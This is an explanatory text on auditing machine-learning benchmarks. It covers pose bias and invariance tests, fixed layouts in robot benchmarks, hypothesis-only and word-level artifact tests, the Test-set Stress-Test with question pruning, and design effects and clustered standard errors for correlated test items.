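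These results fit the suspicion, and so does some theory. In a simplified linear model with more features than training items, Lawrence and colleagues prove that augmentation can hurt when features that change with pose are strongly correlated with features that don't. But the measure is rough. The ModelNet40 ratio isn't on the same scale as the QM9 ratios, because it compares accuracies and they compare errors, and nobody has established a threshold above which augmentation does harm. The measure also worked poorly on MNIST, perhaps because an image's pose, one of only four, carries little information about which of ten digits it shows.

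It also doesn't explain why augmentation helped on QM9. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that small groups of atoms recur in many orientations even though whole molecules don't, so a network benefits from recognising them at any angle. The classifier test gave 65.9% on these small groups, against 98.3% on whole molecules. But this can't be the full explanation, because small patches of ModelNet40 objects also showed little pose bias (55.6% for patches of ten points), and augmentation hurt there.

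### Testing the model

A biased dataset does not settle whether a particular model depends on pose. The MNIST network with augmentation learned from a heavily biased dataset and still did equally well on turned digits. Chiu, Sharp and Bloem-Reddy (2024), in *Randomization Tests for Conditional Group Symmetry*, provide tests that address the model directly. If x is an item and y the output, the null hypothesis of conditional invariance is

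P(y | gx) = P(y | x) for every transformation g in the group.

The invariance hypothesis allows some poses to be more common than others. It requires only that once you know which mug a picture shows, knowing the mug's angle doesn't help you predict the output any better. A related hypothesis, equivariance, applies to outputs that should turn with the object, such as the direction of a mug's handle.

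The test records the orbit of each item, for instance by storing the unrotated picture. It then keeps the orbits fixed, generates new combinations of pose and output that obey the null hypothesis, and measures the MMD between the real and generated combinations. It computes a p-value in the usual way. Chiu and colleagues tried this on simulated particle collisions, in which the momentum of one particle should turn with that of another. With 100 collisions, the tests rejected this relationship at most 0.5% of the time. After the researchers shuffled the particles between collisions, which destroyed the relationship, the tests rejected it 82% to 92% of the time.

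For a model, y is the model's output for x. Chiu and colleagues trained two identical networks on 20,000 MNIST digits, randomly rotating the digits for one of them. After every three passes through the training data, they paused to draw 100 images from a pool of 45,000 rotated test images and record the probabilities that the network assigned to the ten digits. They generated comparison data by rotating the images at random and running the network again. At each pause, they repeated the test 1,000 times with fresh samples, using a threshold of 0.05.

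For the network trained on rotated digits, the test rejected invariance in about 5% of samples from about the 30th pass onward, which is the false-alarm rate. For the other network, the rejection rate never clearly settled. Removing the 9s, which rotation can turn into 6s, gave the same pattern. A rate near 5% means that the test detected no departure from invariance with samples of 100 images, so a small one could remain. Chiu and colleagues also warn against declaring a network invariant based on one test, and against testing repeatedly during training without correcting for the extra chances of a false result.

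### Why upright data are not enough

Chiu and colleagues tested their networks on images they had rotated. Upright images alone could not have shown whether the networks were invariant to rotation. Suppose one model recognises mugs at any angle and another only within 45 degrees of upright. The two can give identical outputs on a hundred upright mugs, and then no statistic computed from those outputs can distinguish them.

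The same problem affects an earlier method that uses no model and tests whether the correct labels are invariant. Christie and Aston (2022), in *Testing for geometric invariance and equivariance*, take an item from the dataset, transform it, find the closest item in the dataset and compare the two labels. They count it as evidence against invariance if the labels differ by more than random noise and the distance between the transformed item and its match could explain. They prove that the test will detect any departure from invariance given enough data, but the proof assumes that data can occur near every possible input. When every mug in the dataset is upright, the closest match to a mug on its side is a distant upright mug, and that distance could explain almost any difference in the labels.

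An auditor who can run the model can test the missing orientations by rotating the items and collecting new outputs, but this is impossible with only a published list of upright items and the model's outputs.

### Photographs from unusual viewpoints

Rotating a photograph of a mug doesn't show its underside, so researchers have built test sets with new views of objects. *ObjectNet* (2019) introduced a large set of real photographs with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Recognition models did 40% to 45% worse on it than on other benchmarks, but pose explained only part of the drop. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the original study had run the models on cluttered scenes instead of the object alone. Classifying the isolated object recovered much of the loss, according to *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021).

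The gap has since almost disappeared. *DINOv3* (2025) reports accuracies of 83.1% on ImageNet and 84.4% on ObjectNet for the image model SigLIP 2, and 82.3% and 80.5% for a version of DINOv3. These scores don't establish invariance to viewpoint. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes the commonly used reduced version of ObjectNet, which omits some classes, as biased. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025), SigLIP 2 got substantially worse at extreme viewpoints while DINOv3 remained mostly stable, although the task was to match views of an object, not to name it.

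Computer-generated images can isolate the effect of pose because the object and background stay the same. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, tested 38 networks this way, and accuracy fell by 14.5% to 45.5%. On real photographs taken from various angles, the average gap was only 5.2%, perhaps because people rarely photograph objects from very unusual angles.

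*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested people and models on pictures of 51 objects without backgrounds, offering two names for each picture. Four of five image networks got every upright picture right, and the fifth missed one. On rotated objects, the best of these networks scored 70.1%, where guessing would give 50%. People with unlimited time scored 98.9%. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the networks, since the researchers had chosen nearly half the rotated pictures because another network had failed on them. On the remaining pictures, the best network scored 82%. Among vision-language models, which process both pictures and text, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7% on the rotated objects, while the GPT-4 and Claude models of the time did much worse on them than on upright ones.

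Returning an object to a familiar view can restore much of the lost accuracy. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) presents a method that generates several views of an object and passes the most typical one to the classifier. The method raised accuracy on the worst viewpoints from 12% to 62%.

Newer vision-language models often recognise a rotated picture but reason poorly about the rotation. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) reports that these models can recognise the rotated version of a picture but can't predict from the original what it will look like. In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on pairs of photographs of an object on a turntable. The models were 87.8% accurate at detecting whether the object had turned, but only 40.5% accurate at classifying the turn as small, medium or large, where guessing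 would give 33.3%.

Wang and colleagues also asked for exact angles, and their results show how a test set with only a few regular angles could have hidden the weakness. Three models that they studied in detail chose 0, 90 or 180 degrees at least 91.8% of the time, and did so even without the pictures. When nine angles were equally common, these models scored 22% to 25%. They were right about every object that had not been rotated, and the published figures imply that they answered "90 degrees" for roughly four in five objects rotated by that amount. The models would therefore have scored about 90% on a test set split equally between those two cases.

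A bias towards ordinary viewpoints can also distort a benchmark of object orientation. In *Every9D-22M*, Sommer, Akopyan and Kortylewski (2026) trained a model to estimate which way an object faces, using ImageNet3D, whose photographs are mostly taken from near the object's own level. The model's estimates were within 30 degrees of the correct orientation for 58.6% of ImageNet3D's test images, but for only 10.2% of images in their own, more varied collection and 4.2% in HANDAL, a set of tools and other objects that people handle. They conclude that a model can score well on ImageNet3D by relying on the usual camera angles. Viewpoint can't explain the whole drop, however, because a model trained on HANDAL, which covers the views from above evenly, still fell from 64.7% on HANDAL to 3.4% on ImageNet3D. The datasets also differ in content, since HANDAL has only 17 categories of object.

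### Robot benchmarks with fixed layouts

CALVIN, a simulated test of robot arms, gives a robot five instructions in a row and counts how many it completes. In training, the blocks on the table start anywhere within a certain range, but the official test puts them in the same places every time. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, drew new block positions from the training range and changed nothing else. The average number completed fell from 4.17 to 3.14 for the model X-VLA, and by 0.75 and 0.50 for two others. The models seem to have adapted too closely to the fixed layout. Unfamiliar positions are not a good explanation for the drop, because the new ones all came from the training range.

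Drawing new task sequences while keeping the official block positions changed these scores by at most 0.11, so a larger test set of the same kind would not have revealed the problem. On LIBERO, another widely used robot benchmark, redrawing the starting states with the official generator changed success rates by less than 1 percentage point. That check keeps every regularity built into the generator, including the camera position. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) recounts that success fell from over 90% to below 30% when researchers moved the camera in a modified version of LIBERO. Camera positions outside the training data are a harder test than new draws from the training range, but a robot has to pass that test to support a claim that it works from any viewpoint.

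Jiang and colleagues found another regularity in SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark. In one task, the robot must stack a green block on a yellow one. The two best of the four models they tested coped with the reverse instruction, but did much worse when the block to be moved started on top of another block instead of on the table. The benchmark's single fixed camera makes height hard to judge, so the models may have learned to act as if every block sits at table level.

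A fixed set of instructions can be as misleading as a fixed layout. Jiang and colleagues built a small model that could not process language and gave it a code for each task instead of the instruction. It scored between 92.4% and 100% on LIBERO's four groups of tasks, so a high score there is not evidence that a robot understands language.

### When a pose bias is harmless

Some pose bias reflects the real world, where mugs usually stand upright. Even Sommer and colleagues' collection, taken from videos that people filmed while moving around objects, contains somewhat more views from the front and slightly above, partly because many objects rest upright. If a kitchen robot will encounter mugs in the same poses as in the test set, the bias does not distort the estimate of its accuracy in use. Pose can also be a useful clue, as it was on ModelNet40, so removing it from a test could make a good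 model look worse than it will be in use.

All this is true of accuracy in that kitchen, but it does not support a claim of invariance, which also covers mugs lying in a sink or upside down on a rack. A test set without such mugs provides no evidence about them.

Even if only accuracy in use matters, a modest number of turned objects can change which model is better. The figures from Lawrence and colleagues imply that on ModelNet40, the network without augmentation is more accurate as long as fewer than about 26% of the objects are in a random pose. On MNIST, it loses its lead once about 2% of the digits are randomly turned. Someone choosing between the networks needs to know how often turned objects will appear and how accurate each network is on them, and a test set of upright objects shows neither.

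The objection is weaker when the alignment comes from software. Gravity keeps mugs upright in every kitchen, but a chemist who prepares molecules with a different program from the one used for QM9 may not get the same alignment. Randomly rotating the molecules raised the error in the dipole moment by 71% for the network trained without augmentation.

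## How can you find wording and answer patterns that give answers away?

People who write thousands of questions reuse certain words, and programs that fill in templates produce some answers far more often than others. If one of these patterns correlates with the correct answer, a model can score well by learning the pattern without doing the task. Reading the questions one at a time rarely exposes this, because the pattern exists only across the set.

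### Partial-input tests

A partial-input test measures how well a model answers items when the essential part of the input is missing. Much of the history of this test comes from natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis, then labels the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" otherwise. The first large English collection, SNLI, has about 570,000 pairs. To create them, online workers read the caption of a photograph and wrote one new sentence for each label.

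Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. The workers who wrote the hypotheses had evidently used shortcuts. To contradict a caption, many added a word such as "nobody" or said the people in it were asleep. Mentions of cats also indicated contradiction, probably because so many captions described dogs. To write an entailed sentence, one that had to be true given the caption, workers replaced "dog" with "animal" or "beach" with "outdoors". The instructions may have encouraged this, since their example of an entailed sentence mentioned animals outdoors.

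In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. On six of them, their hypothesis-only model clearly did better than always guessing the most common label. On one of those six, it scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%. On the other four datasets, it learned nothing useful and gave every pair the same label.

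Gururangan and colleagues then split the SNLI test set into pairs their classifier had labelled correctly and pairs it had not. The best of three leading models at the time, all of which read both sentences, scored 86.5% overall, but 93.4% on the first group and only 72.7% on the second.

### What high and low results mean

A high partial-input score shows that a model could succeed without the missing part of each item, but a model given the whole item may still use that part. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took 300 SNLI pairs that a model could label without the full context and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. For example, one hypothesis has a girl riding her ox in a desert. Rewriting the premise to move her from a green field to the Sahara changed the hypothesis from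 false to true. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would keep giving the old label. A model trained on ordinary SNLI pairs gave the new label about 73% of the time, so it did use the premise, though it was right only 42% of the time when the label changed from neutral to entailment. An auditor needs edited items like these to find out whether a particular model ignores part of the input.

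A low score from a model that sees only part of the input doesn't prove that a dataset is free of giveaway patterns. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a dataset with a code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. For example, "A" with "B" meant entailment, and "A" with "F" meant contradiction. Each code word appeared equally often under every label, so neither one alone helped predict the label, but a model that saw both could score 100% without understanding either sentence. They also found a pattern in SNLI that depends on both sentences. A model that read only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the pairs it had got wrong. In one pair, the premise ended in "camera" and the hypothesis said that a boy was crying. Captions don't usually describe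 people crying in front of cameras, so the pair was probably a contradiction.

For multiple-choice questions, the usual version of the test shows the model only the answer options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined 12 models that write out their reasoning and found that they often choose the correct answer without seeing the question, but in very different ways. In one case, the model chose the only option that did not belong in a kitchen, and this strategy failed when the researchers changed the correct answer to a kitchen item. In other cases, the models recalled relevant facts or inferred the missing question.

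*BenchMarker* (2026) presents a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, including a way to tell whether a model used a shortcut or inferred the missing question. In its example, the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or it might notice that the other three don't degrade and guess that the question is about recycling. The toolkit has language models answer from the options alone and guess the question, and another model compares the guess with the real question. An item counts as having a shortcut only if the models choose the right option but guess the wrong question. This is stricter than checking only whether models can answer without the question. However, it depends on models explaining their choices accurately, and a model that spots the odd one out could still guess the question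 afterwards.

### Testing one word at a time

A partial-input test reports that something gives the answer away, but not what. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, offer a test for single features, which in most of their work are words. The null hypothesis is that the word carries no information about the label. If there are three equally common labels, each should then go with a third of the word's uses. Let n be the number of times the word appears, p̂ the share of those uses that have a given label, and p₀ the share expected under the null hypothesis. The test statistic is

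z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

The denominator is the standard error of the share, so z is the number of standard errors by which the share exceeds its expected value.

Suppose a word appears 300 times and 130 of those uses, or 43.3%, have the label "contradiction". The excess over one third is 10 percentage points and the standard error is 2.7 points, so z is about 3.7. If the null hypothesis is true, a z at least that high has a probability of about 0.00012, or 1 in 8,400.

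That would be strong evidence if the auditor had suspected this word from the start. But an auditor who computes z for every word in a vocabulary of 10,000 should expect about one harmless word to have a z this extreme by chance. At an ordinary significance threshold of 0.01, about 100 harmless words would look suspicious.

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. For 10,000 words, 0.01 becomes 0.000001, or a z of about 4.75. This works because the probability of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, which here is 10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01. The limit holds even if the tests are related, as they are when two words tend to appear together. An auditor who tests every word against each of the three labels has run 30,000 tests, and the z threshold rises to about 5.0. The correction is strict, so it misses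 more real patterns than methods that tolerate a small share of false alarms among the flagged words.

With a z of 3.7, the word with 300 uses fails the corrected test. If the same 43.3% came from 3,000 uses, z would be about 11.6 and the word would pass easily. The share needed to pass falls as a word becomes more common, from 46.3% for 300 uses to 37.4% for 3,000 and 34.6% for 30,000.

Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by a measure of association that, with balanced labels, depends mainly on the share of a word's examples that have a given label. Unless the analyst adjusts for rarity, this ranking favors words that appear only once or twice, and it overlooks common words that appear slightly more often with one label. When Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI, the words with the highest z for the neutral label were "for" and "to". Such slight imbalances seem to affect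 models. Gardner and colleagues took a model trained on SNLI, gave it one word at a time, and compared the 50 words with the highest z for each label with the 50 lowest. The model gave that label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the high group. One-word inputs are very unnatural, so the effect in full sentences could be quite different.

Gardner and colleagues also explain why larger datasets contain more flagged words. Suppose a writer would use "amazing" equally often in positive and negative film reviews, but discards each negative review containing the word with probability r and starts again. The share of uses in positive reviews then becomes 1/(2 − r), or 52.6% if r is 0.1. With two labels and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the word must appear about 8,100 times before this excess reaches the corrected threshold. Collecting more reviews from the same writer makes the bias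 easier to detect but doesn't reduce it.

An auditor has to adjust p₀ if some labels are more common than others. *CKBP v2* (Fang, Do and colleagues, 2023) applied the test to its own evaluation set of about 5,000 statements, such as claims about why people do things, which experts had judged plausible or implausible. About 78% were implausible, so the researchers used each label's overall share as p₀. Had they used 50%, many words with no real link to either label would have looked like signs of implausibility. They flagged 83 of 3,852 words and judged the problem minor because the flagged words were not very frequent. But the test can miss giveaway words in a set this small. By the formula, a word that appeared only in implausible statements would need about 75 uses to pass the corrected threshold.

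The other adjustment is for clustering, because questions from one template repeat the same words. If the 3,000 uses in the earlier example have a design effect of 10, they provide as much information as 300 independent uses, and z falls from 11.6 back to 3.7.

### The Test-set Stress-Test

Many patterns involve more than one word. In CV-Bench, a set of questions about pictures, some questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while bookcases are closer in none of the 42 that mention bookcases. A model could learn these odds without looking at any picture. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, describe a way to find such patterns without guessing their form in advance.

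Their Test-set Stress-Test is for benchmarks in which a model must look at a picture or video. It works as follows:

1. Divide the test set at random into five parts, or folds.
2. Take a language model that can't see images, and train it on the questions, answer options and correct answers in four of the folds.
3. Have it answer the questions in the fifth fold. The score for a multiple-choice question is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Numerical answers get partial credit for being close.
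4. Repeat until each fold has been the fifth. Every question x now has a bias score s(x) from a model that never trained on it.
5. Average these scores to get a score for the whole benchmark.
6. Subtract the score that the same model gets with no training on the benchmark, known as its zero-shot score.

The last step separates what the model already knew from what it learned from the other questions. The benchmark's score measures how much there is to exploit, though a stronger model might find more. It does not estimate how well an ordinary model would do blind, because an ordinary model never sees four fifths of the answers.

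Training on the test set is acceptable here because the purpose is to audit its questions before release. Most benchmarks of this kind have no separate training set, and where one exists, it may not share the quirks of the test questions. The whole procedure took 36 minutes on one processor for a benchmark of 5,130 questions.

Brown and colleagues used a small language model, Qwen2-7B, and got these results:

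| Benchmark | Zero-shot | After training on the other folds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (sizes, numbers and positions of objects in videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (counting, position and depth in pictures) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar (questions chosen because they need the picture) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME (questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
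| MMMU (academic subjects, multiple-choice questions only) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(The gains are calculated from unrounded scores.) Both benchmarks with large gains make their questions from templates. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2", and the longest dimension of every dishwasher is about 90 centimetres. The size of the CV-Bench gain is uncertain because the untrained model often failed to answer with a letter and got the credit a random guess would earn. Marking those answers wrong would raise the gain to 18.4 points.

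An ordinary blind test would not have shown the difference between MMStar and VSI-Bench. Before training, the model scored almost the same on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5%) as on MMStar (24.2%). After training, its score rose by 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions and 5.4 points on MMStar.

A model can learn these patterns without seeing the test answers, because training questions from the same templates have them too. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions that used VSI-Bench's templates but different rooms. Its score rose by 20.4 points when it was given the video and by 18.8 when it wasn't. Without the second figure, the first could look like a large improvement in understanding space.

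Several VSI-Bench questions can concern the same room, so a model that trains on one of them may learn something about another in the held-out fold. When Brown and colleagues repeated the test with all the questions about a room in the same fold, the gain fell only slightly, from 17.9 points to 17.0. The result fell more, from 43.0% to 38.8%, in a faster version of the test that replaces the language model with a random forest, a large collection of simple decision trees. This version uses hand-chosen features, such as an object's average size in the training folds, and a feature can accidentally contain the answer to the question under test. To check for this, an auditor can shuffle the answers in the held-out fold and confirm that none of that fold's features change.

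### Prior knowledge on MMMU

Training on the other questions hardly helped the small model on MMMU, but GPT-4o, a much larger model that OpenAI released in 2024, answered 52.3% of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions correctly without the pictures. That was GPT-4o's best result without pictures on any of the benchmarks where Brown and colleagues tried it.

This is probably because many MMMU questions can be answered from knowledge of the subject. A model that knows some medicine may be able to name a disease from the symptoms in the text, but having seen the answers to art history and accounting questions won't help it do so. This would also explain why, in a family of models with language components of three sizes, blind scores rose with size on MMMU but stayed flat on VSI-Bench. Larger models generally know more, but they wouldn't know the most common answer to VSI-Bench's counting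 questions.

The figure of −0.7 overstates the contrast. If the score is instead how often the model's first choice is correct, training raises it by 5.4 points on MMMU, about as much as on MMStar. So MMMU probably has some learnable patterns, though far fewer than the template-based benchmarks.

High blind scores could also mean that the questions were in a model's original training data. The stress test can't rule this out, since memorised answers would raise the zero-shot score just as general knowledge does. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) took a precaution against this when it applied the options-only test to WMDP-Bio, a benchmark of hazardous biological knowledge. One of its three test models had training data that ended in December 2023, about three months before the benchmark came out, so that model was unlikely to have memorised the answers.

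A model's success without seeing the images undermines the claim that its score measures visual understanding, whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. A designer can fix a lopsided set of answers by collecting more varied ones, but has to write different questions if the existing ones can be answered from general knowledge.

### Removing questions, and the random-removal control

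The quickest response to a flagged question is to delete it, which Brown and colleagues call pruning. They judged the result by the vision-blind gap, which is a model's score with the video minus its score without it. A wider gap means more of the score depends on the video.

For VSI-Bench, each type of question had its own filter, based on statistics such as how close an object's size is to the average for its kind. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. After filtering, the video model trained on 10,000 similar questions scored 48.7 with video, down from 57.1, and 32.0 without it, down from 44.7. The gap between the scores with and without video widened from 12.4 points to 16.7.

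Any large deletion might shift the gap, so the researchers also removed the same number of questions at random and repeated this ten times. The average gap stayed at 12.4 points. Similarly, a second model's gap grew from 19.2 to 26.0 points after pruning but averaged 19.4 after random removal. The gap therefore grew because of which questions were pruned. For five other models, which had lower blind scores to begin with, the gap changed by between −0.5 and +2.2 points.

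Brown and colleagues also ran an automatic version, which removes the questions with the highest bias scores in batches and recalculates the scores after each batch, because deletion can create new patterns. For example, Gururangan and colleagues note that if every contradiction containing the word "no" were removed, the word would appear mostly in neutral and entailed sentences, and a model could learn that pattern instead. When the automatic version removed as many questions as the hand-written filters, it widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7 points. Removing only 1,000 questions left the gap at 12.4 points.

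As a further check, they pruned MMMU, expecting little change. Removing the 100 most suspicious questions raised one model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points. In 1,000 random removals of the same size, the gap ranged from 4.6 to 8.8 points, so the change was well within the range expected by chance.

The improvement on VSI-Bench required removing 54% of the questions, which widens the confidence interval of every score. The balance of topics also changed, since the filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues released the pruned set as a separate benchmark because scores on the two aren't comparable. They did not rerun the stress test on the pruned set.

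Pruning also removes only what the chosen model can detect. When Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2-7B with another language model of similar size, only about 60% of the 1,000 most suspicious questions were the same for both models. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), which filtered 11,990 legal questions down to 8,128, describes this risk in its title. SWAG, an older test of common sense, used wrong answers chosen so that simple classifiers could not spot them, but Feng and colleagues point out that a stronger model solved it easily soon afterwards. If a designer can still write new questions or collect more varied answers, that is usually better than deleting half the test.

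### Is every correlation an artifact?

These methods find correlations, but somebody still has to decide which ones are faults. Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position, arguing that in a test of language understanding, every correlation between a single word and the answer is spurious. The word "amazing" usually signals praise, but it can also appear in a sarcastic complaint or after "not", so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. A test that lets a model do so measures its knowledge of how people usually use the word rather than its understanding of sentences.

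Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this treats very different correlations alike. Suppose everyone who wrote a set of reviews likes pizza. Both "pizza" and "amazing" will then correlate with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" doesn't. A model that relies on "pizza" will fail on reviews by people who dislike it, whereas "amazing" is likely to keep its meaning. The z-test flags both words without distinguishing between them.

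It can also miss words that matter. Suppose half the positive reviews and half the negative ones contain a negation, as in "wasn't disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". No single word then correlates with the verdict, although changing almost any word would reverse it. Eisenstein shows that even a toy language with three-part sentences needs several exact balances before every word is uninformative, and a real language would need far more. Nearly every word will therefore correlate with the answer to some degree, and deciding which correlations are a threat takes knowledge of the subject.

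Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a different argument against this goal. They consider four phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' standard. Yet a model could memorise that "very good" is positive and then misread "not very good". To prevent this, you would have to balance the pairs too, making each phrase positive as often as negative, and then there would be nothing left to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky also think that some correlations are worth learning. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader should assume so unless told otherwise. But they agree that social stereotypes are worth removing.

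Their argument is mainly about the data a model learns from. It has less force against a test set, which can include unusual cases without the model learning the wrong thing from them. As with pose bias, much depends on what the test is meant to show. Gardner and colleagues accept that relying on the word "amazing" is useful for sorting real film reviews accurately, but not for testing whether a model understands negation and sarcasm.

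Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, sort flagged words by two probabilities. The first is the probability that replacing the word would change the correct answer. The second is the probability that adding the word to another item would give that item the same answer. The name of a film's director scores low on both, so it is irrelevant to the answer. The word "not" scores high on the first and low on the second, so it is necessary for the answer but doesn't determine it alone.

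The two kinds of word need different follow-up tests. For a director's name, an auditor can use an invariance test, swapping in other names and checking that the model's output stays the same. That test would penalise a good model if used on "not", because replacing "not" should change the output. The auditor instead needs items that all contain "not" but have different correct answers.

Such items are hard to build without introducing other unfamiliar features. Joshi and colleagues tested a model on pairs in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but does not follow from it. The model had been trained on MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI, and it answered 93.6% of such pairs from MultiNLI correctly. It answered 56.2% correctly on HANS, which other researchers had built to expose reliance on shared words. But HANS also contains grammatical constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such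 as "The senators were helped by the managers", so some of the errors may come from unfamiliar grammar.

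## How much evidence do questions from one template or source give?

Ten questions from one template usually give less evidence than ten independent questions. The difference depends on how many questions share a template and how closely the model's results on them agree.

### From correlated answers to the design effect

Suppose a test has n questions in clusters of m. Each result has variance σ², results from different clusters are independent, and any two results from the same cluster have correlation ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair of different items. Each of the n questions has m − 1 partners in its own cluster, which makes n(m − 1) ordered pairs, and each pair has covariance ρσ². The score is the sum divided by n, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by n²:

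Var(score) = [nσ² + n(m − 1)ρσ²]/n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor σ²/n is the variance for independent questions, and 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect. The standard error grows in proportion to the square root of the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that a design effect of 1.5 makes a confidence interval about 22.5% wider. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent questions that would give the same precision.

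The correlation ρ is the intraclass correlation. It is also the share of the variance in results that lies between clusters. Two results from the same cluster have only one thing in common, which is how far that cluster's success rate lies from the overall average. Their covariance is therefore the variance between clusters, σ_b². If σ_w² is the variance within clusters, then

ρ = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²).

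For example, suppose a model solves 90% of the versions of half the templates and 50% of the versions of the others. Its average is 70%, and the variance of a single right-or-wrong result is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Every template's success rate differs from the average by 0.2, so the variance between templates is 0.2² = 0.04 and ρ is 0.04/0.21, or 0.19. A test with ten versions of each of ten random templates has a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.19 = 2.7. Its 100 questions give as much evidence as 37 independent ones, and the standard error is 7.5 points instead of 4.6.

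Writing more versions of each template helps little. With 20 versions of each, the test's 200 questions give as much information as 43 independent ones. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of clusters divided by ρ, so these ten templates can never give more information than about 52 independent questions. Even a low ρ matters if the clusters are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that for safety prompts in clusters of 25, a ρ of 0.1 reduces the effective sample size to 29% of the number of prompts.

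Repeated answers to the same question form a cluster. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four models each answered 120 prompts five times. Answers to the same prompt had a ρ of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were worth only 407 independent ones. Correlations can be much higher. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez had seven models judge ten times whether an answer matched a reference answer. On a set of 150 items with about equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

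The correlation widens the interval for a claim about similar problems in general, but not for a claim about only the problems tested. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) examined 14 code-writing systems that attempted each problem five times. Treating every attempt as independent made the interval too narrow by a factor of about 2.05 for the general claim. It made the interval too wide by a factor of 1.96 for the claim about the tested problems, because the choice of problems then adds no uncertainty.

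### Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap

An analyst can also calculate the standard error directly, without estimating ρ first. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. For each cluster, the analyst adds up how far its results lie above or below the overall score s̄, then squares the total. The standard error is

SE = (1/n) √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )² ),

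where s_ic is the result on question i of cluster c. Take the earlier example of ten mugs with ten photographs each, where the model gets eight mugs entirely right and two entirely wrong. The score is 0.8. Each of the eight mugs contributes (10 × 0.2)² = 4, and each of the other two contributes (10 × −0.8)² = 64. The total is 160, and √160/100 is 12.6 points, as before. The formula also works when clusters differ in size.

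Miller's results imply rough values of ρ. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, or about 16 per passage, and accounting for clustering tripled its standard error. That implies a design effect of about 9 and a ρ of about 0.5. The same calculation gives a ρ of about 0.3 for MGSM, which has ten versions of each question, and 0.1 for RACE-H, which has three or four questions per passage.

An alternative, the cluster bootstrap, draws whole clusters at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original test, and then recomputes the score. It repeats this thousands of times, and the spread of the scores estimates the uncertainty. The *evalci* library includes this method. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) used 1,200 pairs of research proposals, and each group of six pairs shared the same background literature. Resampling whole groups made the intervals for four models 11% to 27%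 wider, but the ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* demonstrates a third approach, a mixed model. The simplest version for clusters gives each cluster a random shift in difficulty and estimates how much the shifts vary. It assumes that every cluster has the same internal correlation, while the clustered standard error does not. If the two methods disagree, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) suggests checking whether some clusters are more uniform than others.

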